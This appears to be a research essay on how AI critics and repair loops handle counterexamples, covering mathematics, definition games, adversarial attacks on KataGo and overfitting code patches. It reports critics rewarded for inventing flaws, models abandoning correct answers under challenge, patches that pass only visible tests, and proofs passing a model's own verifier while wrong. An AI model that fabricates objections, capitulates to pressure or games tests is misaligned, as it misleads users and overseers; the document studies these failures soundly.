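The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map meets the conjecture's condition. But (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. A reader can check this by hand. At the second point, 1 + xy is −1/2, and the first coordinate of the output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. Checking the determinant takes longer but is routine algebra. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) treats the case as a clear example of a result that was quick to check once found. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) extended the construction to every dimension above two.

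Other counterexamples are harder to check. In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that any space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. Two spaces are smoothly equivalent if some map between them is smooth in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates how this differs from topological equivalence with y = x³, which maps the number line to itself. The map is continuous in both directions, but its inverse has a vertical tangent at zero, so it isn't smooth there. The line is still smoothly equivalent to itself, because another map, y = x, is smooth in both directions. To prove a counterexample to the Poincaré conjecture, mathematicians therefore have to rule out every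 possible map. They do this with an *invariant*, a quantity that must be the same for any two smoothly equivalent spaces. If it differs, no smooth equivalence exists, but proving that it differs can be very hard.

OpenAI's Lean proof establishes that at least one "exotic" sphere exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. It does not cover the papers' further claim that infinitely many exist. The lead paper also gives a different argument for the main result, using theory that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped develop. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, notes that nobody has yet formalized that argument in Lean, and has started a public project to do so.

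### Are models especially good at counterexamples?

As of August 2026, almost all of the most famous problems solved by language models had been solved by counterexample. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) asked whether models are especially good at finding counterexamples, and found that it isn't obvious what counts as one. For example, Vinogradov proved that every odd number above some N is a sum of three primes. Technically, his N is a counterexample to the claim that no such N exists. But the work went into proving something about all the odd numbers above N, and nobody would describe the result as a counterexample.

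*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October, of which 78 (21%) were counterexamples. Most of the results were general proofs, so this later count doesn't support the idea that models have a special talent for counterexamples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models in November.

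These successes show what a model can find, but they don't establish the rate used in the survival formula. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and got full or partial results on 372. Some of the remaining conjectures are presumably false, but nobody knows how many, so the share of false conjectures that the model missed is unknown. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a conjecture is true, even from a model this capable.

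### Objections to correct work

Every program in REFUTE is wrong, so assuming there is a mistake never counts against a model. In ordinary use, the work being checked may have no flaw, and a model may invent one.

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that such critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critique to a person's 63% of the time. But the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, and pushing them to find more real bugs led them to report more false ones. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

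A critic can also reach the right verdict for an invented reason. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic trained to grade proofs and rewarded for matching human experts' grades. It could earn that reward by giving a bad proof a low grade and citing flaws that weren't there. The team then added a check on whether the cited flaws were real. The average quality score of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed as accurate as before.

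In a more recent case, from July 2026, fourteen models from different developers received the formula for the Jacobian counterexample without access to web search. Seven confirmed that it was correct. Five, more than a third, wrongly rejected it, arguing that the determinant wasn't constant. One ran out of space, and one asked for more information. The models reached similar conclusions when told that a cat had produced the formula by walking on the keyboard. One question can't establish a false-alarm rate, but this one needed only routine algebra.

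When most claims are right, even a moderate rate of false alarms can make most of a critic's objections wrong. Suppose that 90 of a proposer's 100 claims are true, and that a critic objects to eight of the ten false claims and a fifth of the true ones. The critic then raises 26 objections, 18 of them mistaken.

The result of a challenge also depends on whether the proposer keeps its position. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) asked ten models questions and then challenged their answers without giving an argument. The models changed their answers 46% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 17% on average. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on mathematics and medical questions. Objections moved the models from a wrong answer to a right one in about 44% of cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one in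 about 15%. Objections with invented citations did the most harm. These models are now old, so the figures shouldn't be read as current rates.

Models' readiness to accept objections is also useful, because they often need to be told what is wrong. When Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to improve its own answers without feedback, it gained only 1.8 percentage points. Large models given specific feedback got their answers close to perfect within five turns. A model that follows good feedback so closely will probably follow bad feedback too, so objections need checking before it acts on them.

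### Which checks to trust

Formal proof is the most reliable check. By the day after Alpöge's post, two independent proof checkers had confirmed the Jacobian counterexample. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz used Isabelle (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026), and others used Lean.

The main risk is that the formal statement doesn't match what its author meant. Li and colleagues thank a reader for pointing out an error in their formulation of the conditions a counterexample had to satisfy, which no proof checker could have detected. Of the 372 results that OpenAI released in October, 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking this is easiest when the formal statement is short and uses standard definitions. As Leech and colleagues point out, one result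 in the release, about where the Riemann zeta function can be zero, has a formal statement of only nine lines and uses the definition of the function in Lean's standard library.

Running a program comes next. It can settle a question about a particular input, and anyone can repeat it, but the answer is reliable only if the program is correct. If the "correct" solution in a REFUTE task had a bug, the script could accept a false counterexample. Symbolic algebra would prove that the Jacobian determinant is always −2, while calculating it at a thousand random points would only make that very likely. For an exotic sphere, no list of test cases could rule out every smooth map.

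Expert opinion is slower and less certain, though experts can judge whether a formal statement means what it should. Several mathematicians independently verified the Jacobian counterexample, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Longer arguments are harder to review. Within four days of the October release, three of the proofs were withdrawn and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Outside mathematics, experts may disagree about what counts as a counterexample, as Drucker and Mahowald's raters did over everyday definitions.

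Another model's opinion is the weakest of the four methods, as the disagreement over the Jacobian formula shows. But it takes the least effort to get, and a designer can make it more useful by requiring the critic to supply something that a stronger method can check. For example, an objection that the determinant varies should have to include a point where it isn't −2. A short calculation at that point would then show that the objection was wrong.

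## Do repeated rounds of attack and repair improve a definition?

In *The Counterexample Game*, published in May 2026, Drucker and Mahowald tested a repair loop on definitions that no proof checker can verify, such as a definition of "friend". The definitions became more accurate for about two rounds, and after that they mostly became longer.

### How the game works

Drucker and Mahowald chose 20 concepts, including *game*, *friend* and *expert*, and the verbs *accuse*, *cheat*, *lie*, *forgive*, *consent* and *know*. Each chain began with a short seed definition. In every round, one model instance attacked the current definition and another repaired it. Afterwards, a model judge rated the counterexamples as valid or invalid and scored the definitions for accuracy.

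One set of chains used a mixture of language models and ran for 50 rounds, for a total of 6,000 cycles of attack and repair. The other used only Claude Opus 4.5 and ran for 10 rounds, or 1,200 cycles. Both totals work out to six chains per concept, enough to show that a concept that caused trouble in one chain generally caused trouble in the others.

Drucker and Mahowald also varied whether the models saw the history of their chain or only the current definition. There was good reason to expect the history to help, because without it a repairer may delete an awkward clause that was added to block an earlier counterexample. The critic may then raise that counterexample again.

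### Longer definitions, but no more accurate

| | Mixed-model chains | Claude Opus 4.5 chains |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds per chain | 50 | 10 |
| Cycles of attack and repair | 6,000 | 1,200 |
| Counterexamples rated valid at the start | 48% | 69% |
| Counterexamples rated valid later | 9% | 17–30% |

In the mixed chains, the definitions grew from 11 words to 95, but their accuracy ratings stopped rising after round 2 of 50. Access to the history of earlier rounds did not help either, which suggests that forgetting them was not the main problem.

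The fall in valid counterexamples may not mean that the definitions kept improving, since their accuracy ratings did not keep rising. A 95-word definition may be harder to attack than an 11-word one because it has more clauses for a critic to overlook. A counterexample that ignores one of those clauses fails even if the definition is wrong about something else.

The fall also meant that, by the end of the mixed chains, about ten in eleven repairs responded to an objection that the judge would later reject.

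Drucker and Mahowald also used a model to label the separate criteria within each definition. For *expert*, these included deep knowledge of a field, recognising patterns, and understanding principles rather than just having knowledge. The requirement to understand principles appeared and disappeared about four times per chain. This could happen if, for example, a critic described a master boatbuilder who works entirely by feel, and the repairer dropped the requirement. Another critic might then describe someone who has memorised a textbook without understanding it, and the repairer would put the requirement back. Both repairs would be reasonable, but together they would return the definition to where it started.

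Other concepts were more stable. For example, giving up resentment was part of the definition of *forgive* in almost every chain. Some of the changes may also be labelling errors, since a criterion can seem to have disappeared when a model has only reworded it.

### A good counterexample and a disputed one

The stressed poker professional from the first section is a good counterexample to "A game is an activity done for fun." Hardly anyone would deny that poker is a game, and the player is clearly not having fun. The case also shows that the definition wrongly depends on the player's mood.

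Children's make-believe, which also came up as a counterexample in the *game* chains, is harder to judge. Suppose a repairer has replaced the requirement of fun with fixed rules and a way of winning. Children pretending to be pirates have neither. If make-believe is a game, the new definition is too narrow. But a reader could reasonably say that the children are playing without playing a game, in which case the definition needs no repair. The disagreement is about whether the word "game" applies, not about what the children are doing.

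Two raters can therefore disagree without either being careless. Weinberg (2026), in *Where Intuitions Conflict*, describes the philosopher Joshua Knobe's hypothesis that even one person often has conflicting intuitions about the same case. If so, a rater who must answer "valid" or "invalid" reports whichever intuition is stronger at that moment, and a repair loop treats the answer as settled.

### How far to trust the ratings

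In the check on 60 counterexamples, people accepted 32% and Opus accepted 60%. Pairs of human raters agreed on 57% to 78% of the items. Two people who each accepted 32% of the items at random would agree on about 56% of them, so the pair that agreed least did little better than chance. The pair that agreed most did much better, so the raters were responding to something in the counterexamples, but a single person's verdict is weak evidence.

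The same figures show that Opus was much more reliable when it rejected a counterexample than when it accepted one. Five people rated each of the 60 items. Their verdicts agreed with Opus in 108 of 120 cases (90%) for the 24 items it rejected, but in only 84 of 180 cases (47%) for the 36 it accepted.

If these proportions held throughout the Opus chains, people would have accepted about 35% of the first attacks, compared with Opus's 69%, and about 16% to 21% of the later ones. Acceptance would still decline after the first attacks. This projection is rough because the 60 items were probably not typical of the chains. Opus accepted twice as large a share of them as it did in most later rounds.

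In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of positions in philosophy, AI safety, politics and other subjects, and rated them by hand. They give an example of how a model can be too generous. One position claims to derive a moral conclusion from two purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia thinks Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and she is right about everything she believes. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

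One critique's objection, that the first premise already contains an "ought", is plausible but wrong. The premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks she is wrong can accept it. The moral claim enters with the second premise, which states that her beliefs are true. Three expert raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it an excellent critique. In a repair loop, a repairer relying on that score would have tried to fix the wrong premise.

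### Why did the improvement stop?

Drucker and Mahowald think that poor criticism is part of the explanation, and the first round supports them. The seed definitions were short and, judging by the one for *game*, easy to refute. Even so, the judge rejected 52% of the first counterexamples in the mixed chains and 31% of those from Opus. Later failures are harder to interpret because the definition kept changing, and an objection that worked against one version may not apply to the next.

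The repairs were poor too. When a critic found a valid counterexample, the repairer often just added to a list of exceptions, although it had been instructed not to. Such fixes would explain why the definitions grew so much. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that the models may also have taken length as a sign of quality, a known tendency called *verbosity bias*. If the judge shared that bias, it would have overrated the later definitions, and their true accuracy may even have fallen.

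Validity rates alone can't show how much of the failure is due to the critic and how much to the repairer. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) gives an example from a loop that builds web pages. Visitors to one page couldn't sign a petition because the code confused opening the petition with signing it. Two critiques correctly judged the page faulty, but only one identified this confusion, and the repair based on it worked. The other recommended changing how a pop-up window closed. The repairer made that change as instructed, but visitors still couldn't sign. A judge that recorded only whether each critic had found a faulty page would have marked both as correct. Similarly, a valid counterexample can show that a definition is wrong without showing the repairer which part to change.

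Some concepts may have no exact definition. Wittgenstein argued that games share no single feature, only overlapping similarities like those between members of a family, though the philosopher Bernard Suits later defended a definition of *game*. The same concepts tended to cause trouble in every chain, which fits this explanation to some extent. A simpler explanation for the differences between concepts is that the models may have learned good definitions of some from their training text, since they did comparatively well with *lie*, *consent* and *know*, which philosophers have analysed at length.

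The lack of an exact definition can't be the whole explanation, however. If every definition of *game* has exceptions, a capable critic should be able to find valid counterexamples indefinitely, but in the mixed chains they became rare. The critics probably often missed clear counterexamples, given their poor results against the seed definitions, although the remaining exceptions may have been borderline cases that the judge rejected.

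The task design probably made matters worse. The chains ran for a fixed number of rounds, and each round required a new counterexample and a new definition, even if the current definition had no clear fault. A critic that has run out of good objections then produces a bad one, and the repairer changes something that may have been right.

Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, measured the effect of compulsory revision on computer programs, where hidden tests can show whether a change did harm. They had a small model revise faulty programs three times, even if an earlier revision had succeeded. When the model received up-to-date test results, 82.0% of the programs were correct after one revision but only 67.3% after two, so the second revision must have broken at least 18% of the programs the first had fixed.

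Gao and colleagues describe the trade-off with a simple formula. Let q be the share of programs that are correct, α the chance that another revision fixes an incorrect program, and β the chance that it breaks a correct one. One more revision changes the share of correct programs by

(1 − q)α − qβ

This is negative whenever q is above α/(α + β). For example, if a revision fixes 30% of incorrect programs and breaks 10% of correct ones, it lowers accuracy once over 75% of the programs are correct. At exactly 75%, the repairs and the damage cancel out, so the average stays flat while individual programs keep changing between right and wrong. A definition is seldom simply right or wrong, but this is much like what happened in the Counterexample Game, where accuracy stayed level while criteria were added and removed.

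Another experiment by Gao and colleagues bears more directly on invalid counterexamples. They gave a somewhat larger model programs that were already correct and allowed it to return them unchanged. It broke the program in 4 of 135 runs when the test results were accurate, and in 34 of 135 when they came from an earlier, faulty version. Those results were true of the earlier version, just as a counterexample can be sound against an earlier definition, but acting on them damaged the correct program. So allowing a repairer to leave work unchanged does not protect the work from a mistaken objection that the repairer believes.

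The most plausible explanation combines these causes. The early objections were often good enough to correct obvious faults in a crude definition. Once those faults were fixed, most objections were invalid, but the repairer still had to act on them. Loops that repair software also make most of their progress early. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) compared several such tools across tasks and models, and found that most of the achievable gains came in the first three or four steps. A similar plateau therefore occurs outside philosophy, though the philosophical definitions reached theirs a little sooner, after round 2.

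### Would people or newer models do better?

The experiment shows that this loop of attack and repair stopped helping, but it doesn't show that people would have done better under the same rules. Drucker and Mahowald did not have people play the same game, and they acknowledge that a fair comparison would require it. Philosophers have long refined definitions through counterexamples, but they choose which objections to answer and can drop an approach that isn't working. People who had to produce a counterexample and a new definition in every round might also end up with long, cluttered definitions.

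Stronger models have appeared since Opus 4.5, and they may be better critics and judges. Cooper and colleagues found that newer models' rankings of philosophical critiques were generally closer to those of the study's main human rater. On a measure of ranking errors where random scoring gets 0.173, GPT-4o scored 0.146 and GPT-5 scored 0.080. But extra reasoning before the answer made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.086 with it and 0.090 without it. Cooper and colleagues suspect that models learn this kind of reasoning mainly from mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that it doesn't carry over well to philosophy.

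A stronger model may also not be enough. *Is Three the Magic Number?* found that the behaviour of repair loops depended more on the design of a tool's workflow, checks and feedback than on its model. In the Counterexample Game, a stronger model would still have to object in every round, and the repairer would still have to act on unchecked objections.

No replication of the Counterexample Game, or published reply to it, seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, doesn't discuss the experiment but is much more optimistic about the general approach. He expects AI systems to make progress in philosophy by testing positions against counterexamples on a scale that people can't match, though he grants that no well-documented case exists yet of AI solving a philosophical problem. He expects the most from decision theory, formal epistemology and axiomatic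 metaphysics, where a system can translate a theory into formal terms and use software to construct counterexamples. In those fields, a program can do the checking that Drucker and Mahowald's loop left until the end, so he and they could both be right.

The *AI Philosophy Competition* will soon provide a looser test of newer models. It invited essays written mainly by AI, with a deadline of 31 October 2026, and its judges include the philosophers David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. The organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027. Entrants could give the models some guidance and had to explain how they produced each essay. Their explanations may show whether repeated criticism helped, but measuring how much would require a version of each essay produced without it.

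## Why do repairs stay shallow, and what makes them deeper?

The definitions in the Counterexample Game turned into lists of special cases. Mathematicians have repaired theorems in a similar way. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) uses an imaginary classroom discussion to retrace how they responded to counterexamples to a formula about solids, and names each type of response. Most of these responses only protect the formula from a solid that contradicts it. One response, *lemma incorporation*, also identifies the step of the proof that fails for that solid.

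### Euler's formula and the picture frame

A polyhedron is a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. Euler's formula is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

In this proof, we imagine that the surface is rubber, remove one face and stretch the rest flat on a table. The university notes *MATH 348 lecture 31* compare this to popping a balloon. Since one face is gone, we now need to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat figure. We draw lines between corners until every face is a triangle. Each line adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. We then remove triangles one at a time from the outside, in an order that also preserves the total, until only one is left. It has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

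A picture frame is a counterexample to the formula, and Campbell's *Grappling with Monsters* lists it among the "monsters". Suppose the frame is made of four straight pieces of wood, each with four long faces, and the joints count as edges. It then has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces equals 0.

*Monster-barring* means denying that the frame is a polyhedron and changing the definition to exclude it. Someone who does this every time can reject every counterexample, but the formula becomes true by definition.

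*Exception-barring* means accepting the counterexample and narrowing the claim. A piecemeal version would be "all polyhedra except picture frames", which fails for a frame with two openings, where the total is −2. A more cautious version restricts the formula to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. That claim is true, but it excludes some solids that fit the formula, such as an L-shaped block, which has 12 corners, 18 edges and 8 faces (12 − 18 + 8 = 2).

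Lemma incorporation means returning to the proof to find the step that fails for the frame. Removing one face from the frame leaves a surface that still wraps around the opening and cannot be stretched flat. The repair makes this step a condition, so the formula now covers only polyhedra that can be stretched flat once a face is removed. This condition excludes the frame with two openings, even if no one has thought of that shape yet, and still includes the L-shaped block.

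The philosopher Gregory Currie describes the change as replacing the claim "everything with property P has property Q" with "everything with property P′ has property Q", where P′ combines the premises of the proof. If the counterexample satisfies every stated premise, the proof must also depend on an unstated one, which the repairer has to find and add.

One such repair may not be enough. A small cube glued to the middle of a larger cube's top face gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3, although the solid has no hole through it. This time the step with the triangles fails. The top face is now a ring around the small cube, so a line from its outer edge to its inner edge adds an edge without adding a face. The theorem therefore needs a second condition, that no face is ring-shaped. Lemma incorporation still took two rounds, but each dealt with a whole class of solids.

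The repairs to the claim about ab dividing n followed the same pattern. The exception for even numbers was piecemeal, while the condition about common factors addressed the cause of the failure. In both examples the repairer could work out why the claim failed, but the definitions in the Counterexample Game had no proofs, so the repairer had no steps to check against the counterexample.

### What a shallow repair costs

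In a 1988 paper on learning theory, the computer scientist Dana Angluin analysed learners that propose a rule and revise it after each counterexample until it is confirmed. Counting the counterexamples such learners need is one way to measure the difference between shallow and deep repairs.

Suppose there are 1,024 cases, numbered 0 to 1,023, and the true rule is that a case counts if its number is 512 or higher. The first claim, that every case counts, is wrong about cases 0 to 511. One proposer repairs it by adding each counterexample to a list of exceptions. Each repair corrects only one case, so this proposer needs 512 rounds. After 50 rounds the claim is still wrong about 462 cases, and a critic choosing cases at random would find a fault 45% of the time.

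Another proposer assumes that the true rule has the form "counts from case t upward", which leaves 1,024 possible rules. After each counterexample, it discards the rules that the case contradicts and proposes the middle remaining one. For example, if the first counterexample shows that case 300 does not count, the threshold must be above 300, so the proposer tries 662. The critic answers that case 600 counts, although the new rule excludes it. That eliminates every threshold above 600, leaving 300 rules after two counterexamples.

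The first counterexample may eliminate only one rule, because the opening claim was not in the middle. Each later one eliminates the proposed rule and every rule on one side of it, which together make up at least half of the remaining rules. Ten counterexamples are therefore enough, whichever ones the critic chooses.

The saving comes from what the proposer assumes about the true rule. It must already know that the order of the cases matters and that a single cut-off separates them. If the even-numbered cases were the ones that counted, no threshold would fit and the proposer would run out of rules, whereas the list of exceptions would be complete after 512 rounds. A proposer that assumed nothing would have to consider all 2^1024 possible sets of cases. Halving that number repeatedly could take 1,024 counterexamples, one for each case.

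Accepting an invalid counterexample also does more harm when the repair is general. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts that case 700 doesn't count. The threshold proposer discards every threshold up to 700, including the correct one, and its best remaining rule is wrong about 189 cases, while the proposer with the list adds one mistaken exception. Most of the later objections in the Counterexample Game were invalid, so repairers that drew a general lesson from each one might well have done more damage than those that listed exceptions.

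### New attackers in Go

The board game Go is a good test of whether a repair generalises, because the rules determine who has won. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and plays far better than any human on average. In 2023, researchers trained an attacker that beat it in 97% of games. The attacker lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the ring. The attacker was otherwise weak and lost to human amateurs, and beginners can easily learn to defend against the trick.

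In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first was already in use: KataGo's developer, David Wu, had added hand-written positions containing such rings to the program's training. For the second, the team trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they built a program on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo's usual convolutional network works mainly from small neighbourhoods, and some people had blamed the weakness on this.

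Training on rings worked well against known attacks. The version of KataGo trained on the extra positions never lost to the original attacker, and the defender from the nine rounds lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against each finished program. Go programs play better when they examine more positions before each move, so the table includes the number of positions examined. For KataGo, 64 positions are enough to play at a superhuman level.

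| Defence | New attacker's method | New attacker's win rate | Positions examined per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Extra positions, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Extra positions, May 2024 | Ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, attacker from the last round | Ring | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, attacker trained separately | Ring | 81% | 512 |
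| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the computing power that went into the defender. The nine rounds still helped, since the attacker's win rate fell to 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. By comparison, *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the ring attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version of KataGo fell to 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

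Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one, with changes to the size of the ring and the stones inside it that matter little to a person defending against them. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained that there are enormously many kinds of ring fight, depending on the size of the ring, the space inside it and the neighbouring groups. Rings are rare when the program plays itself, and what it learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well. An attacker settles on the first flaw that works, so training against that attacker corrects only a small part of the weakness.

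The gift attack exploited a different mistake. KataGo needlessly let the attacker capture two stones and then needed to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating positions made that capture illegal. The rule almost never matters in this shape, and the developer found that the network's predictions did not account for it.

Later work in Go has not settled the matter. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed transformer and convolutional layers. In games that began with a ring already on the board, 720 in all, the original attacker beat the mixed network 24% of the time and a purely convolutional one 70% of the time. But they didn't train a new attacker. Against the transformer program built by Tseng and colleagues, the original attacker won only 2.5% of games, at a lower search setting, but a retrained version won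 78%. In an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, David Wu says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but that nobody knows how to make a network reliable on all of them.

The same thing has happened outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Training it against an attacker cut that attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%. A new attacker then succeeded mostly by exploiting a weak point elsewhere in the network's input.

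### Patches that pass the known tests

A model that repairs software can also fix the failing case without fixing its cause. Software researchers call a patch *overfitting* if it passes the tests its author could see but fails others. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how common this is for 449 real problems in Python projects. For each problem, one tool used a language model to write a patch, and another used the same model to write a test. If the patch failed the test, the model could revise either of them up to 15 times. The researchers then ran the project's own tests, which the model had not seen.

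In one example, an administration page displayed data in Python's notation instead of JSON. The model's test checked one simple value. The model's revised patch displayed that value correctly but showed a blank placeholder for any value that can't be written as JSON. The hidden tests required the page to show such a value in its original form.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed the model's test without revision | 229 | 176 |
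| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 50 (22%) | 58 (33%) |
| Patches that passed only after revision | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 14 (64%) | 13 (59%) |

The revised patches were much more likely to be wrong, probably in part because they were for harder problems. Eight of Claude's 22 revised patches passed the hidden tests. One of those had been correct before revision, and two other patches went from correct to incorrect, so the loop gained only five correct patches overall. When Ahmed and colleagues let the models revise against the hidden tests for the new behaviour, 6% of Claude's passing patches and 11% of GPT-4o's still broke something that had worked before.

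Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Overfitting also affects developers' published scores. According to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), an analysis found that results on SWE-bench, a widely used set of real software problems, overstated the share of problems solved by an average of 6.2 percentage points.

Stricter tests are only part of the answer, because a test can catch every incorrect patch by rejecting all patches. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark of 82,579 correct and incorrect patches for 619 tasks, therefore measures whether tests written by models accept the correct patches as well as reject the incorrect ones. It finds that a test can succeed at rejecting incorrect patches and still be unreliable.

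### Which remedies help?

One idea is to withhold the counterexample so that the repairer can't write a fix for that case alone. Ahmed and colleagues hid the test from the model. In a stricter version, they also hid details such as which line seemed to be at fault, and told the model only that its patch had failed.

| What the repairer could see | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: passed the model's test, and also the hidden tests | GPT-4o: the same |
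|---|---|---|
| The test and the details | 22, of which 8 | 22, of which 9 |
| The details | 18, of which 5 | 17, of which 5 |
| Only that the patch had failed | 14, of which 6 | 16, of which 5 |

Hiding the test reduced the number of patches that passed it but didn't produce more correct ones. Between 57% and 72% of the passing patches still failed the hidden tests, and the samples are too small to rank the conditions. Withholding the counterexample also removes some of the information a repairer needs to find the cause of an error.

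Withholding some counterexamples until the repairs are finished can reveal that the repairs are shallow, as the hidden tests did here, but it doesn't make the repairs deeper.

A length penalty is still only a proposal for loops like the Counterexample Game. Drucker and Mahowald had a model rate how concise the definitions were, and the average fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5, but the repairers were under no pressure to improve that score. A length penalty would discourage long lists of exceptions, but it wouldn't reliably favour deeper repairs, because "all convex polyhedra" is shorter than the condition about stretching a surface flat, and "everything counts" is shorter than the true threshold rule. Some training games set word limits for critics' objections but not for repairs.

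Newly trained critics have the best record at exposing shallow fixes, as the Go experiments show, but it is less clear whether training against them produces a deep fix. Nine rounds of this training made KataGo harder to beat without removing the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might remove it. Producing one with their own training loop would take a lot of computing power, because finding the attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. Training attackers against many different defenders may also help. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that this kept the attackers from all settling on a narrow class of attacks.

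Using different language models as critics does not necessarily improve the results. In the Counterexample Game, the judge accepted 21% of the counterexamples from the mixed-model chains and 36% of those from Claude Opus 4.5 alone. The mixture included older and weaker models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

Letting the critic decline to object would avoid some unnecessary repairs. Drucker and Mahowald's experiment couldn't test this because its critics had to produce a counterexample in every round. The program-repair loop stopped as soon as a patch passed the model's test, but most of the patches it revised until they passed were still wrong. Stopping early can prevent damage to a correct claim, but it doesn't make the earlier repairs deeper.

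A critic may also stop too soon. In the Go experiment, the attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the defenders they had trained to beat. Those defenders looked robust, but the attacker from round nine beat all of them. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had become stuck during training. Stopping the loop at the first failed attack would have left a vulnerable program in place.

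The remedy closest to lemma incorporation would require the repairer to name the assumption that the counterexample violates and change the claim there. None of these experiments required this. The loop that repaired web pages gives it some indirect support, since the page worked only after a critique identified the confusion between opening a petition and signing it. A fair trial would give two repairers the same counterexamples, require only one to name the faulty assumption, and test both on new cases that violate the same assumption. For Euler's formula, the frame with two openings would be one such case, and the L-shaped block would show whether the repair had excluded too much.

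A model can blame the wrong assumption, as Claude Opus 4 did when it endorsed the mistaken critique about Aunt Dahlia. For claims without a proof, the proposer would first have to write down its reasons, and the error may lie in something it left unstated. The judge should also confirm that a counterexample is valid before anyone generalises from it, because a broad repair based on an invalid counterexample can do far more harm than one unnecessary exception.

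## What have research systems that keep only surviving claims produced?

Google DeepMind's Aletheia, DeepSeekMath-V2 and Google's Co-Scientist all generate claims, try to refute them and keep the survivors, some of which outside experts have checked. When Aletheia attempted 700 open problems in December 2025, more than two thirds of the proofs that passed its own check were wrong, and only four answered an open question for the first time. Newer mathematical systems do much better. In biology, laboratory tests supported about half of the hypotheses tested, but people had chosen which ones to test.

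### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a system with three parts that all run on Google's Gemini model. A generator writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, a verifier looks for flaws and decides whether the proof passes, and a reviser makes repairs. In a flowchart from Google DeepMind (2026), a proof that the verifier finds correct becomes the final answer, and one that needs minor fixes goes to the reviser. The loop ends when the verifier approves a proof or the attempts reach a preset limit. If they reach the limit, Aletheia can report that it has no solution.

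Feng and colleagues separated the verifier because the model could recognise flaws it had missed while writing once it could no longer see its working. They suggest it may miss these flaws because training encourages it to bluff when it has no proof, or because a long chain of reasoning makes a false conclusion look better supported than it is.

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many conjectures, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia on the 700 problems that the site then marked as open. Mathematicians graded the proofs that Aletheia's verifier passed.

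| Stage | Problems |
|---|---|
| Marked as open | 700 |
| Passed Aletheia's verifier | 212 |
| Clear enough for mathematicians to grade | 200 |
| Correct under some reading of the problem | 63 |
| Correct under the intended reading | 13 |
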